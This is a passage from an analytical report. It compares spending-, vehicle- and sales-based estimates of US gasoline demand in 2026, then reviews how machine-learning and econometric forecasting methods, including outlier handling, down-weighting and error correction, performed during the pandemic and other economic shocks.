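| Estimated gallons | 100.0 | 97.3 |

Demand appears to fall 2.7 percent even though nobody uses less fuel. Switching from premium to regular gasoline has the same effect. Energy Aspects thinks this partly explains the spending estimates. But the example assumes that a fifth of all gallons moved to stations 48 cents cheaper, which is a lot of switching for one month. If a tenth moved to stations 20 cents cheaper, the error would be about 0.6 percent.

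Snacks and drinks could cause a larger error. Suppose that $15 of every $100 spent at gas stations goes on things other than fuel. If fuel prices rise 20 percent and people buy the same things as before, spending rises to $85 × 1.2 + $15 = $117. Dividing by 1.2 to adjust for the higher price gives $97.50, an apparent fall of 2.5 percent. Liberty Street Economics treats all spending at gas stations as a close proxy for gasoline and does not mention correcting for this. The official retail sales series it used as a check has the same problem, because it includes everything the stations sell. *Retail Sales Rose in March* (2026) reports that this series rose 15.5 percent.

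The switching error may also affect the New York Fed's results by income. Households earning less than $40,000 spent 12 percent more on gasoline and appeared to buy 7 percent less, while those earning over $125,000 spent 19 percent more and appeared to buy 1 percent less. The economists used a separate price index for each group, but these figures imply that both indexes rose by about 20 percent. If poorer drivers were quicker to find cheap stations, the method would count part of their savings as lower consumption. Some of the gap in consumption is probably real, since a similar but smaller one appeared when prices rose in 2022.

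### Vehicles, receipts and pumps

Vehicle data avoid the problem of prices, but the sample may not represent all drivers. Connected cars tend to be newer, so their owners probably have higher incomes. Higher-income households cut back least in the New York Fed's data, so a sample with too many of them would understate the fall in fuel demand. Energy Aspects does not explain how Kayrros corrects for this.

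Distance driven is also an imperfect measure of fuel use. Americans drove more in 2025 than in 2024 but used 1 percent less gasoline because their cars were more efficient, according to an EIA analysis reported in JM Financial Services' *US motor gasoline consumption falls 1% on year in 2025* (2026).

Energy Aspects reports that the Kayrros series has tracked monthly demand more closely than spending data have, but gives no error figures and no percentage change for March. Its gasoline chart is even weaker as independent evidence, because it averages the vehicle data with card transactions and EIA's own weekly figures.

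Energy Aspects also notes that the number of transactions at gas stations held up. That is weak evidence about fuel demand, because people may stop more often and buy less each time. If 100 purchases of 12 gallons become 110 purchases of 10.5 gallons, transactions rise 10 percent while gallons fall almost 4 percent. Upside (2026), whose app gives drivers cash back, reported a similar pattern in spring 2026, with more trips but weaker demand than in previous years.

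Published counts of gallons sold disagree on whether fuel demand rose or fell from February to March. *Research Shows March Fuel Demand up Slightly Despite Rapid Price Increases*, from the fuel information company OPIS, reports a rise of 1.3 percent in OPIS's data and 1.6 percent in Upside's, though OPIS's volume was 5.6 percent lower than in March 2025. OPIS's *How Consumer Gasoline Demand has Fluctuated Alongside the Conflict in Iran*, based on about 35,000 stations, describes a fall in all five regions, steeper than in 2024 or 2025. Drivers who switch to cheaper fuel at stations outside a sample can also distort its count of gallons.

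### What the official figures show

The official weekly data for March were out by 1 April. Gasoline supplied over the previous four weeks was 1.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the EIA report reproduced in *Crude Oil Stocks for Week Ending March 27 2026 HIGHLIGHTS* (2026). *Crude Oil Stocks for Week Ending JUNE 26 2026 HIGHLIGHTS* (2026), which reproduces a later EIA report, shows a fall of 2.6 percent for June. The September figure is from the more complete monthly data, as reported in *美国9月汽油需求同比下降1.24% 或减少11.2万桶/日 至890万桶/日* (2026) by the Chinese financial website 东方财富网.

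| Gasoline measure | Period in 2026 | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by prices (Liberty Street Economics) | March | −3% | February |
| Gallons sold (Upside) | March | +1.6% | February |
| Gallons sold (OPIS) | March | +1.3% | February |
| Gallons sold (OPIS) | March | −5.6% | March 2025 |
| Product supplied, weekly data | Four weeks to 27 March | +1.3% | A year earlier |
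| Product supplied, weekly data | Four weeks to 26 June | −2.6% | A year earlier |
| Product supplied, monthly data | September | −1.2% | A year earlier |

For March, the vehicle-based estimate was closer than the spending estimate to the official data on product supplied. Energy Aspects argues that wholesalers were running down their tanks in March and April. If so, product supplied understated how much fuel drivers burned, but that does not explain why the spending estimate was further off.

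The case is not conclusive, because the New York Fed's figure measures the change from February and the official one measures the change from the previous year. The weekly data can also be off by about 2 percent, almost as much as the fall being measured. A fall of 3 percent is not implausible either. The Upside economist Tom Weinandy puts the price elasticity of fuel demand at about 0.1, so a 20 percent rise in prices would reduce demand by about 2 percent.

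Later figures also suggest that drivers responded only slightly to higher prices. Gasoline demand was already shrinking by about 1 percent a year as cars became more efficient, so September's fall of 1.2 percent was close to that trend. Yet the average price that month was $4.36 a gallon, 37.6 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Fuel Prices* (2026). Demand fell more in June, when prices were only about 21 percent higher than a year earlier. Either drivers responded unevenly or changes in uncounted stocks still affected the weekly figures.

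The shock also affected diesel and jet fuel. Energy Aspects' US trucking indexes weakened in late April and recovered in May, which the firm attributes partly to freight moving by rail. In the official data, supplies of diesel and heating oil were up 5.6 percent on a year earlier in the four weeks to 27 March and down 1.9 percent in the four weeks to 26 June.

In the Middle East, the number of flights fell more than Kayrros's estimate of jet fuel use, because airlines mainly cancelled short flights within the region. Suppose an airport has 60 short flights that burn 3 tonnes each and 40 long ones that burn 60 tonnes each. If airlines cancel half the short flights, the number of flights falls 30 percent but fuel use falls only 3.5 percent.

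## Which methods were more accurate on other economic series?

No method was the most accurate on every series. In one-month-ahead forecasts of UK jobs, output and retail sales from 2011 to 2019, most machine learning models had errors within about 5 percent of an autoregressive (AR) model's. During the pandemic, some errors were much smaller than the AR model's and others much larger, often for the same model on different series. In the newest direct comparison, from October 2025, penalizing large coefficients was essential, and a neural network predicted US unemployment no better than a linear model.

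### One set of models, four UK series

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ran 20 models on 12 UK series, so their results can show how much a method's success depends on the series. The models could use 112 UK indicators and 19 US ones, with data starting in 1998.

The table shows errors relative to the AR model for predictions one month ahead. The first number in each cell is for 2011 to 2019 and the second is for 2011 to 2020. The numbers are square roots of the published ratios, which compare mean squared errors.

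| Model | Hours worked | Employment | Industrial production | Retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1.05 → 1.22 | 1.21 → 1.18 | 1.02 → 0.87 | 1.10 → 0.82 |
| Lasso | 1.01 → 1.28 | 0.99 → 1.21 | 1.03 → 1.33 | 1.02 → 0.84 |
| Ridge regression | 1.02 → 1.31 | 0.99 → 1.04 | 1.02 → 0.82 | 1.06 → 0.83 |
| Random forest | 0.98 → 1.17 | 1.00 → 1.01 | 1.02 → 0.97 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Forest with regressions in its leaves | 1.03 → 0.83 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 1.01 → 1.20 | 0.97 → 1.38 |
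| Neural network | 1.01 → 1.02 | 1.00 → 1.02 | 1.02 → 0.86 | 1.01 → 0.85 |

Adding less than a year of data greatly changed the models' ranking. With the added data, the forest with regressions had the lowest error of all 20 models for hours worked and the second highest for retail sales. Its errors up to 2019 were within 3 percent of the AR model's for all four series, so neither result was predictable from them.

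Only two models beat the naive forecast for industrial production, and only one did for retail sales. Both series probably fell steeply and then rebounded within a couple of months, so a model that carried part of the last fall forward would have predicted further losses just as the recovery began. For hours worked, carrying the fall forward seems to have helped. The successful forests responded faster than the AR model and selected the regression to apply mainly from other labour market data, such as vacancies.

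The table that should give separate results for 2020 exactly repeats the 2011 to 2020 figures for jobs, output and retail sales. The four error ratios of 0.83 to 0.88 given for hours worked in 2020 match that table, so they probably describe the longer period. The ratios for 2020 alone should be similar. Adding 2008 to 2010, which includes the financial crisis, to the test period changes the four ratios by no more than 0.01, which suggests that most of the squared error comes from 2020.

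### When the last crisis is a bad guide

A model that does well in one crisis can fail in the next. One of the UK models, a ridge regression that also used moving averages of each predictor, had a relative error of 0.88 for unemployment three months ahead from 2011 to 2019. Adding 2008 to 2010 to the test lowers the error to 0.75, so the model was especially good around the financial crisis. Adding 2020 instead raises it to 1.61. The government supported jobs that year, and unemployment rose much less than the collapse in output would normally imply.

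Housing costs are an even clearer case, and here the separate figures for 2020 are available. The target is the housing part of the UK retail price index, one month ahead:

| Model | 2011–2019 | January–November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.24 | 7.67 |
| Lasso | 1.21 | 4.43 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 3.14 |
| Forest with six past values in its regressions | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The training data contained only one recession, in 2008 and 2009, when output and housing costs fell together. Most of the models with many predictors therefore predicted that housing costs would fall again in 2020. The forest in the last row bases its regressions only on past housing costs and uses the other data to determine when those regressions should change. An economist would have known that the 2008 recession began with housing and the 2020 one did not, but the models could not learn this from one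 example.

More data sometimes helped. For manufacturers' prices in 2020, giving a random forest moving averages as well as monthly values lowered its relative error from 0.95 to 0.74. The most important predictor was the average change in oil prices over six months. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues think the averages kept the forest from overreacting to one-month swings in oil prices.

### Regression trees and GDP

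*Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (Huber, Koop and colleagues, 2020) nowcasts GDP in Germany, Spain, France and Italy. It compares a benchmark, a linear mixed-frequency vector autoregression (VAR), with a model that replaces each of the VAR's equations with the sum of 250 regression trees.

A simplified version of the method, with a single tree for Germany, shows how it handles an extreme event. With data up to the end of 2019, the tree first splits the months by the previous month's GDP growth. When the first half of 2020 is added, the tree gets a new first split, at an extremely large fall in industrial production. The six pandemic months go down one branch, and the rest of the tree is unchanged. In a linear regression, those six months would have changed the coefficients that apply to every other month.

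Up to 2019, the tree model's nowcasts were slightly better than the linear model's, with some exceptions. Its advantage became much larger when the test included the first two quarters of 2020. Huber and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tree model widening its margin of error in time, which gave the extreme GDP figures a higher probability.

That is useful, but it is not the same as a more accurate central estimate. Suppose two models both predict no change in GDP, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other with 5, and GDP then falls 10 percent. Both central estimates miss by 10 points, but the outcome is 10 standard deviations from the first model's estimate and only 2 from the second's. The second model therefore does much better on a score based on the probability each model gave to the outcome.

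Babii and colleagues tested nowcasts of US GDP over a period that includes the financial crisis but not the pandemic. The sparse-group lasso was more accurate than the AR model, but an ordinary lasso was not. Both lassos are linear models with a penalty, so the difference came from how they handle a predictor's lags.

### Weekly indexes and energy use

The Weekly Economic Index of Lewis, Mertens and Stock is about the simplest way to use daily and weekly data. It extracts one common factor from ten US series, including jobless claims and fuel sales, and expresses it on the scale of annual GDP growth. Nicolas Woloszko's OECD Weekly Tracker uses a neural network to estimate GDP growth from Google searches. The tracker differs from an AR model in both its data and its type of model, so its accuracy alone doesn't show which change helped.

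Garrón and Ramos (2025), in *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, come closer to measuring what a weekly index adds. They nowcast yearly growth in energy use per person in the 50 US states, which the government publishes about 18 months after the year ends. Their model is a linear MIDAS regression fitted to all the states together, using the latest available figure for energy growth, quarterly income, monthly electricity sales and a weekly index for each state that other economists built with a dynamic factor model.

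They tested it on 2009 to 2018 and updated each nowcast every week. The benchmark was the average growth rate in past years:

| Point in the year | Newest electricity data | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Week 8 | December | 0.97 |
| Week 12 | January | 0.87 |
| Week 13 | February | 0.82 |
| Week 17 | March | 0.77 |
| Week 45 | October | 0.64 |

The error fell in steps, mostly when new electricity figures came out. Between weeks 5 and 8 and between weeks 13 and 16, only the weekly index was new, and the relative error changed by less than 0.01. Electricity sales are a large part of energy use, whereas the weekly index describes the economy in general. The index still helped, since the model with all three kinds of data ended the year about 10 percent more accurate than one with electricity sales alone, but some of that gain came from the income data.

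The relative error also varied widely around the average. In week 45, it was below 0.39 in the best tenth of states and above 1 in the worst tenth. The historical average is also an easy benchmark to beat, and the test included no shock like the pandemic.

Garrón and Ramos then used the energy nowcasts to estimate carbon dioxide emissions, whose official figures take about nine months longer to appear. The same combinations of predictors worked best. A model that predicted emissions directly from the economic data was slightly more accurate than one that first estimated energy use, especially for the lower end of the range of outcomes.

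### A neural network against its linear twin

A neural network and a linear regression usually differ in several ways at once. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*. Each neuron in their network leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the usual kind of neuron and setting it to 1 makes the whole network linear, so comparing the two versions measures what nonlinearity adds.

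Small neural networks, with at most two hidden layers of eight neurons, were used to predict the change in US unemployment one month ahead from 130 monthly series that begin in 1960. The network size and the strength of the ridge penalty were chosen based on prediction errors for 1980 to 1999, and the resulting model was tested on 2000 to 2024.

The network and the linear version made nearly identical predictions. With the settings that worked best before 2000, the network's average miss was 5 percent smaller than that from always predicting the historical median, and the linear version's was 7 percent smaller. Neither gain was clearly larger than chance would produce. Without a penalty, the network did 50 percent worse than the median, and the linear version did 13 percent worse.

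The network and its linear version were both more useful for judging the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. Chi and colleagues also predicted the 95th percentile, the level that the change should exceed in only 5 percent of months. The score penalizes an underestimate 19 times as much as an overestimate of the same size. With settings chosen in the same way, the network beat the constant by 17 percent, and the linear version beat it by 28 percent. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the linear version was better than the network, but there is no sign that nonlinearity helped.

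The results below for all these comparisons are RMSEs relative to the benchmark, except for US unemployment, where they are mean absolute errors.

| Target | When predicted | Method | Benchmark | Calm years | Test with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK hours worked | 1 month ahead | Forest with regressions | AR | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| UK industrial production | 1 month ahead | Forest with regressions | AR | 1.01 | 1.20 |
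| UK housing costs | 1 month ahead | Ridge regression | AR | 1.24 | 7.67 |
| GDP, four euro countries | Same quarter | 250 trees | Linear mixed-frequency VAR | Slightly better | Much better |
| US GDP | 1 month before quarter's end | Sparse-group lasso | AR | – | 0.67 |
| US GDP | 1 month before quarter's end | Lasso | AR | – | 1.04 |
| US unemployment | 1 month ahead | Neural network | Historical median | – | 0.95 |
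| US unemployment | 1 month ahead | Linear version | Historical median | – | 0.93 |
| US unemployment | 1 month ahead | Neural network, no penalty | Historical median | – | 1.50 |
| US state energy use | During the year | Panel MIDAS | Historical mean | 0.97 to 0.64 | – |

### Nonlinearity, more data, faster data or shrinkage?

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* is the most systematic attempt to find out where the gains come from. It covers five US series (industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and an interest rate spread) from 1980 to 2017, at horizons from one month to two years. The researchers changed one feature of a model at a time and compared the two versions' errors for the same series, month and horizon. They scored each prediction as

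R² = 1 − squared miss / variance of the series

Suppose the variance is 0.040, and replacing a linear regression with a random forest lowers the squared error from 0.030 to 0.026. R² then rises by 10 points, from 0.25 to 0.35. If every month were like this, the RMSE would fall by 7 percent.

| Change to the model | Effect on R² |
|---|---|
| Linear to nonlinear | Gains in most cases, up to 23 points, larger at long horizons |
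| Past values only to 134 series | Gains on average, larger at long horizons |
| Factor model to lasso, ridge or elastic net | No gain on average, losses of up to 20 points |
| Simple formula to cross-validation for choosing settings | Almost none on average |
| Squared errors to the loss used in support vector regression | Usually a loss |

The study calls nonlinearity "the true game changer", which seems to contradict Chi and colleagues, but the forecast horizon partly explains the difference. For industrial production one and three months ahead, the most accurate models were linear regressions with a penalty. In recessions, a linear factor model was best for that series at one, three and nine months. One of the nonlinear methods, a kernel regression that gives more weight to similar past months, could reduce accuracy at very short horizons when it had many predictors.

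The forecast horizon doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Chi and colleagues also found nearly identical predictions for unemployment a year ahead. They fed all 130 series into small networks, while the earlier study mostly applied forests and kernels to a few common factors, and the studies cover different periods. Chi and colleagues' result is newer and isolates the effect of nonlinearity more cleanly, but they tested only one kind of nonlinear model and predicted fewer series. For predictions a month ahead, both studies mostly suggest that nonlinearity should not be a forecaster's first priority.

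Nonlinearity may still improve accuracy in turbulent times. In the earlier study, when the models had many predictors, a rise of one standard deviation in economic uncertainty added about 35 points to the gain from nonlinearity. In the last 20 years of the test, that effect was only about 10 points, and tight financial conditions had a larger effect of 20 points. The UK results fit this only partly, since the forest that was so accurate for hours worked in 2020 failed on output and retail sales.

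Shrinkage differs from the other features because a model with more than a hundred predictors hardly works without it. The two US studies are compatible on this point, because a factor model also limits complexity, by compressing many series into a few factors. The earlier study found only that other methods rarely do this better. The lasso did worst when it had to pick a few predictors from many that move together. Babii and colleagues' results for US GDP suggest that a penalty designed for time series can avoid some of that loss of accuracy.

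The evidence on how heavily to penalize large misses has changed since the pandemic. Up to 2017, support vector regression generally lost accuracy by penalizing large misses less, mainly in recessions, and its successes came from its nonlinearity. But Chi and colleagues found that after the outbreak in 2020, models fitted by minimizing squared errors gave erratic predictions, while those fitted by minimizing absolute errors, which penalize large misses less, still gave plausible ones. A model should probably learn a lot from an ordinary recession, but a few months as extreme as April 2020 can outweigh the rest of the data.

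None of these studies varied only the speed of the data. The energy nowcasts suggest that a monthly series that measures part of the target helps more than a weekly one that measures the economy as a whole. Similarly, in nowcasts of jobless claims in spring 2020, a full week of searches about how to file helped far more than the daily financial and news series that Borup and colleagues tried.

Satellite data improved nowcasts in two studies. Bricongne, Meunier and Pical (2021), in *Can satellite data on air pollution predict industrial production?*, found that daily nitrogen dioxide readings significantly improved monthly nowcasts of industrial production compared with models based on business surveys and past output, especially in crises. d’Aspremont, Ben Arous and colleagues (2024), in *Satellites turn “concrete”*, used infrared images to detect whether about 500 cement plants were running.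 Their index was more accurate than the benchmark models for both cement production and construction, and neural networks were significantly more accurate than the other methods. The researchers attribute the networks’ advantage to the daily data on individual plants, which give a network far more detail to learn from than a single national series.

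## Why do models miss the start of a shock, and what reduces the error?

Models miss the start of a shock mainly because their inputs have not changed yet, or because they were trained on calm years and respond only weakly when the inputs do change. The best-known remedies are meant to keep the shock from distorting the model's coefficients once it is in the data. They improved some forecasts from May 2020 on, but none could have predicted the first jump in jobless claims.

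### Three causes of failure

Sometimes nothing in a model's data reflects the shock. An AR model might predict this week's claims, in thousands, as 44 + 0.8 × last week's. On Thursday 19 March 2020, the latest official figure was 281, so the model would have predicted 44 + 0.8 × 281 = 269 for the current week. The official figure for that week was 3,283. Different coefficients could not have fixed this, because a model that turned 281 into 3,283 would also have predicted millions of claims after every earlier week with a figure near 281.

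Adding the missing cause as a new input is difficult when it was absent from past data. The number of Covid infections, for example, is zero in every month before 2020, so a regression on those months cannot estimate the effect of infections. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) adds a Covid variable to a model of unemployment and industrial production, but the variable only helps once the data include the pandemic. Larson and Sinclair got around this by using the states that declared emergencies early to predict claims in the others.

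A model can also have the right input and respond too weakly. Suppose each extra point of a search index means 10,000 more claims if it comes from people who are about to file. The index also moves because of news stories and school essays, and in calm years these unrelated searches account for four fifths of its variance. Least squares then gives a coefficient of

10,000 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 2,000 claims per point

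where 1 is the variance from people about to file and 4 is the variance from everyone else. This is the best coefficient for calm years, when most movements in the index mean nothing. Then layoffs push the index up by 100 points. Claims rise by a million, and the model predicts a rise of 200,000.

Both problems appear in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery* (Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2020), which nowcasts US GDP growth for the first quarter of 2020 with the monthly data available at the end of April. Employment had fallen only 0.5 percent in March, and the models that used it predicted, on average, that GDP would grow at an annual rate of 2.0 percent. Industrial production had fallen 5.55 percent, but the models that used it predicted a GDP decline of only 1.3 percent. The first official figure was a decline of 4.8 percent.

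The third cause appears after the shock has entered the data. Let x be last week's claims and y this week's, both in thousands above their average. Least squares estimates the AR coefficient as

φ = Σ xy / Σ x²

Suppose a model predicts each week's excess in claims over the average, y, as φ times the previous week's excess, x, with both measured in thousands. If 100 calm weeks give Σ xy = 8,000 and Σ x² = 10,000, then φ = 8,000/10,000 = 0.8. In the weeks ending 21 and 28 March 2020, raw claims were about 2,700 thousand and 5,600 thousand above average. Including this one pair adds 15,120,000 to Σ xy and 7,290,000 to Σ x², which raises φ to 2.07. The model then predicts that any excess will roughly double every week. For the week ending 4 April it predicts almost 12 million claims, while the first official count was 6.2 million.

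### Dropping the extreme months

The simplest way to protect the coefficients is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2021) does this with a VAR of eleven US series. Its coefficients are estimated on data from 1964 to January 2020, and each forecast starts from the latest figures. Schorfheide and Song published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so hindsight could not have influenced the results.

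Dropping data did not improve the model's predictions for the start of the shock. On 30 April 2020, the model predicted that GDP would fall 2.8 percent in the second quarter and unemployment would average 5.2 percent, but GDP fell 9.4 percent and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent.

A month later, the model had the data for April. With the old coefficients, it predicted that GDP at the end of 2020 would be about 20 percent below its December 2019 level. When Schorfheide and Song included the pandemic months in the estimation, the predicted shortfall was more than 40 percent. The first official growth rates imply an actual shortfall of about 3 percent. Dropping the extreme months removed much of the error, but the forecast was still far too pessimistic. Past economic shocks had lasted a long time, and the model predicted that this one would too.

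From July 2020, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey by the Philadelphia Fed. By January 2021, the central forecasts were nearly the same whether or not the estimation included the extreme months. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only the data from March to June 2020. Their comparison with the survey covers six quarters, and they judged it from charts because there were too few forecasts for meaningful averages.

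An economist can leave the two extreme weeks out of the estimation and still use them in the prediction, because they distort the estimate of φ but are the best available evidence of the level of claims. With φ = 0.8 and claims 5.6 million above average in the week ending 28 March, the AR model predicts about 4.7 million claims for the next week. If the economist also treated the two weeks as missing when predicting, the model would predict a nearly normal week. The actual count was 6.2 million, much closer to the first prediction.

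Other extreme values are best ignored. US personal income rose about 12 percent in April 2020 because the government sent out relief payments, and a one-off payment is of little use for predicting income a month later. A model cannot easily distinguish such values from useful ones using the numbers alone.

### Giving extreme months less weight

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the extreme months but reduce their influence. In a version with one series, their model is

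y_t = φ x_t + s_t ε_t

Here ε_t is a shock of normal size and s_t is a multiplier, which is 1 in every month before March 2020. Dividing the equation by s_t makes the shocks equally large in all months:

y_t / s_t = φ (x_t / s_t) + ε_t

Least squares on these divided data minimizes Σ (y_t − φ x_t)² / s_t², so each observation has weight 1 / s_t². If the shocks in a month are ten times larger than normal, that month gets 1/100 of the normal weight.

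For jobless claims, even a hundredth is far too much. This table applies different multipliers to the extreme pair of weeks in the example above:

| Multiplier s | Weight of the extreme pair | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 1/250,000 | 0.80 |
| Pair dropped | 0 | 0.80 |

The multiplier has to match the size of the shock, so Lenza and Primiceri estimate it from the data. In a monthly model of US employment, spending and prices, they found values of about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April had 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month. When they gave all months equal weight, the model's estimates of how a rise in unemployment affects the economy became explosive. With the multipliers, the estimates were very similar to those from data ending in February 2020.

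If the result is so similar, dropping the months seems easier. Lenza and Primiceri object that it makes the model far too confident, because a model that has never seen the pandemic expects the next months to be as calm as 2019. In their version, the multiplier fades gradually after May:

s = 1 + (s in May − 1) × ρ^(months since May)

They had no later data, so they started by assuming that ρ was about 0.8. With that value and a multiplier of 20 in May 2020, shocks would be about 16 times their normal size in June 2020 and 2.3 times in May 2021.

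The method's weak point is ρ, which controls how slowly the extra volatility fades. Schorfheide and Song tried the method in 2021 and got similar central forecasts, but the estimated ρ was so high that the margins of error became unreasonably wide. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) runs into the same problem with quarterly European data, where ρ is about 0.98 and the extra volatility barely fades. It estimates a separate multiplier for each quarter instead. The multipliers rise in the first half of 2020 and again in early 2021, which a steady decline cannot reproduce.

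Schorfheide and Song conclude that dropping the months is a good alternative, but their results partly support the objection. In July 2020, their model gave a 90 percent probability range for future unemployment, and unemployment then fell below that range. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the journal version of their paper, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it may.

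### Separating brief outliers from lasting turbulence

Both methods require someone to decide which months are extreme. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, let the model decide. They started from a standard stochastic volatility model, in which the typical size of shocks drifts from month to month. Such a model treats every increase in volatility as lasting, so they added a second component:

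typical shock = lasting volatility × outlier factor

The outlier factor is 1 in most months. Occasionally it rises to between 2 and 20 for one series in one month, with a probability that the model estimates from the data. The preferred version also allows for smaller and more frequent outliers.

The estimated volatility of US payroll growth was below 10 before the pandemic. In April 2020, the standard model raised its estimate to almost 60 and forecast that volatility would stay there. The outlier version raised its estimate of total volatility to about 90 but its estimate of the lasting part was only about 12, so its margins of error for later months were much narrower.

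The predictions for payrolls in May 2020 show how much a model's treatment of volatility can matter:

| Model | Predicted change, annual rate | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | −136% | −11.3% |
| Standard stochastic volatility | −17.8% | −1.5% |
| With outliers | −20.1% | −1.7% |

Employers added jobs that month, so all three models were wrong, but the constant-volatility model had by far the largest error. Nearly all of the improvement came from letting volatility vary, and the outlier factor hardly changed the central prediction.

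The benefit of allowing for outliers is in the margins of error. Carriero and colleagues scored models by the probability they assigned to the actual outcomes. From March 2020 to February 2021, the models that allowed for outliers did best, though almost all of their lead over the standard model came from the first four months. A version that treated extreme values as missing did much worse than the standard model, even from July 2020 on. This is further evidence that ignoring extreme data makes a model overconfident.

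Allowing for outliers makes forecasts slightly worse in calm times. From 1985 to 2007, the preferred version assigned about 14 percent less probability per month to the actual outcomes than the standard model did. In a longer test from 1975 to 2017, the accuracy of its central forecasts one month ahead was within about 1 percent of the standard model's, and its full range of predictions was up to 15 percent better two years ahead.

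### Correcting a forecast by its latest error

A forecaster whose model was 50,000 claims too low last week can simply add 50,000 to this week's prediction. Suppose a structural break has made the model too low by a constant amount b, and it also makes random errors with a standard deviation of σ. Adding the latest error removes b but brings in last week's random error:

average squared error without correction = b² + σ²

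average squared error with correction = 2σ²

The correction therefore helps only if b is larger than σ. A compromise is to add half of the latest error. This table shows the RMSE in claims when σ is 10,000:

| Share of latest error added | No break | Break of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 51,000 |
| Half | 11,200 | 27,400 |
| All | 14,100 | 14,100 |

A model that adapts quickly recovers sooner after a break, but it also reacts to noise in calm weeks, which here raises its error by 41 percent. No setting is best in both columns, and a forecaster does not know in advance whether the next week will be calm.

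The table also assumes that the break stays the same size, which was not true of jobless claims in 2020. It is possible to apply the correction to the national AR model of Larson and Sinclair, using the percentage errors they published:

| Week ending | Original error | Error after adding last week's miss |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | −91% | −90% |
| 28 March | −71% | −26% |
| 4 April | −25% | +42% |
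| 11 April | +6% | +37% |
| 18 April | −1% | −8% |
| 25 April | +5% | +6% |

The correction would have had no effect in the first week, helped a lot in the second and overshot in the next two. Over the nine weeks to 16 May, it would have lowered the RMSE by about 15 percent and left the mean absolute error almost unchanged. Correcting by a percentage would have been much worse, because the nowcast for 21 March was only about an eleventh of the official figure. Multiplying the next nowcast by eleven gives roughly 19 million claims instead of 5.8 million. Larson and Sinclair tried several methods designed to adapt after breaks, but these typically did worse than their main models.

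The state-level results show the same trade-off. For the week ending 4 April, the AR models' predictions were too low in almost every state. The panel based on emergency declarations had no clear bias, because it could adjust freely to each week since the declaration. By mid-May the AR models' bias had mostly gone, and the panel's flexibility had become a disadvantage because its predictions were more scattered around the official figures.

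### Borrowing the errors of an earlier crisis

Last week's error is no help in the first week of a shock, but errors from an earlier crisis might be. Foroni and colleagues took the errors that each of their models had made from the third quarter of 2008 and added them to the same model's predictions from the first quarter of 2020. They also tried fitting the models only to data from 2008 to 2011. These are their average nowcasts of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2020, when the first official figure was −4.8 percent:

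| Monthly indicator | Original | Corrected by 2008 errors | Fitted to 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Employment | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | +1.2 |
| Stock market volatility (VIX) | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | +2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | +3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Average miss, in points | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

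The correction reduced the average miss by over 40 percent, but it made the nowcast worse for industrial production, which had been the best indicator in the financial crisis. Several of those models had been too pessimistic about the third quarter of 2008, so the correction made them more optimistic in 2020, when they were already too optimistic. The six nowcasts all concern the same event in a single quarter, so they provide very little evidence.

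The correction was less successful for the recovery. With industrial production or employment as the indicator, the corrected forecasts suggested that GDP might not regain its pre-pandemic level even by the end of 2022, but it did so in 2021. The correction had projected the slow recovery from the financial crisis onto a recession with a different cause.

Foroni and colleagues warn that the correction can greatly increase errors when it is not needed, so a forecaster also has to know that a crisis has begun. That was obvious in April 2020, but it might not be in the early weeks of a less visible downturn.

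### The New York Fed's suspended nowcast

The New York Fed ran into these problems with its weekly nowcast. At the end of the first quarter of 2020, its model estimated that growth for that quarter was 1.7 percent. The bank suspended publication in September 2021 because volatile pandemic data had made the model hard to estimate. It launched a new version on 8 September 2023 (New York Fed, 2023).

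The new model combines several of the remedies above. According to Almuzara and colleagues, it lets the volatility of each factor and series change over time, and an outlier factor of 2 to 5 can absorb a one-time surprise. It also has a separate Covid factor that is active only from March to September 2020. It uses all data since 1985, rather than only the latest 15 years as the old model did, because it can allow for periods with different volatility and long-run growth.

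Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have predicted from 2006 on, using the data available at each date. For the second quarter of 2020, its nowcast changed dramatically:

| Point in 2020 | Nowcast of second-quarter GDP growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Before 1 April | +1.4% |
| 3 April | −2.2% |
| Mid-April, after two business surveys | −16.4% |
| Early May, after the April jobs figures | −143.1% |
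| Next update | −105.4% |
| Day before the first official figure | −36.4% |
| First official figure | −32.9% |

The May nowcast was impossible because GDP cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The model had adapted quickly to a real collapse in employment, but it predicted an equally extreme fall in output as a result. Its margins of error did not reveal the problem. After the April re-estimation, the 68 percent probability range for GDP growth was only 6.5 points wide, but the May nowcast was off by 110 points.

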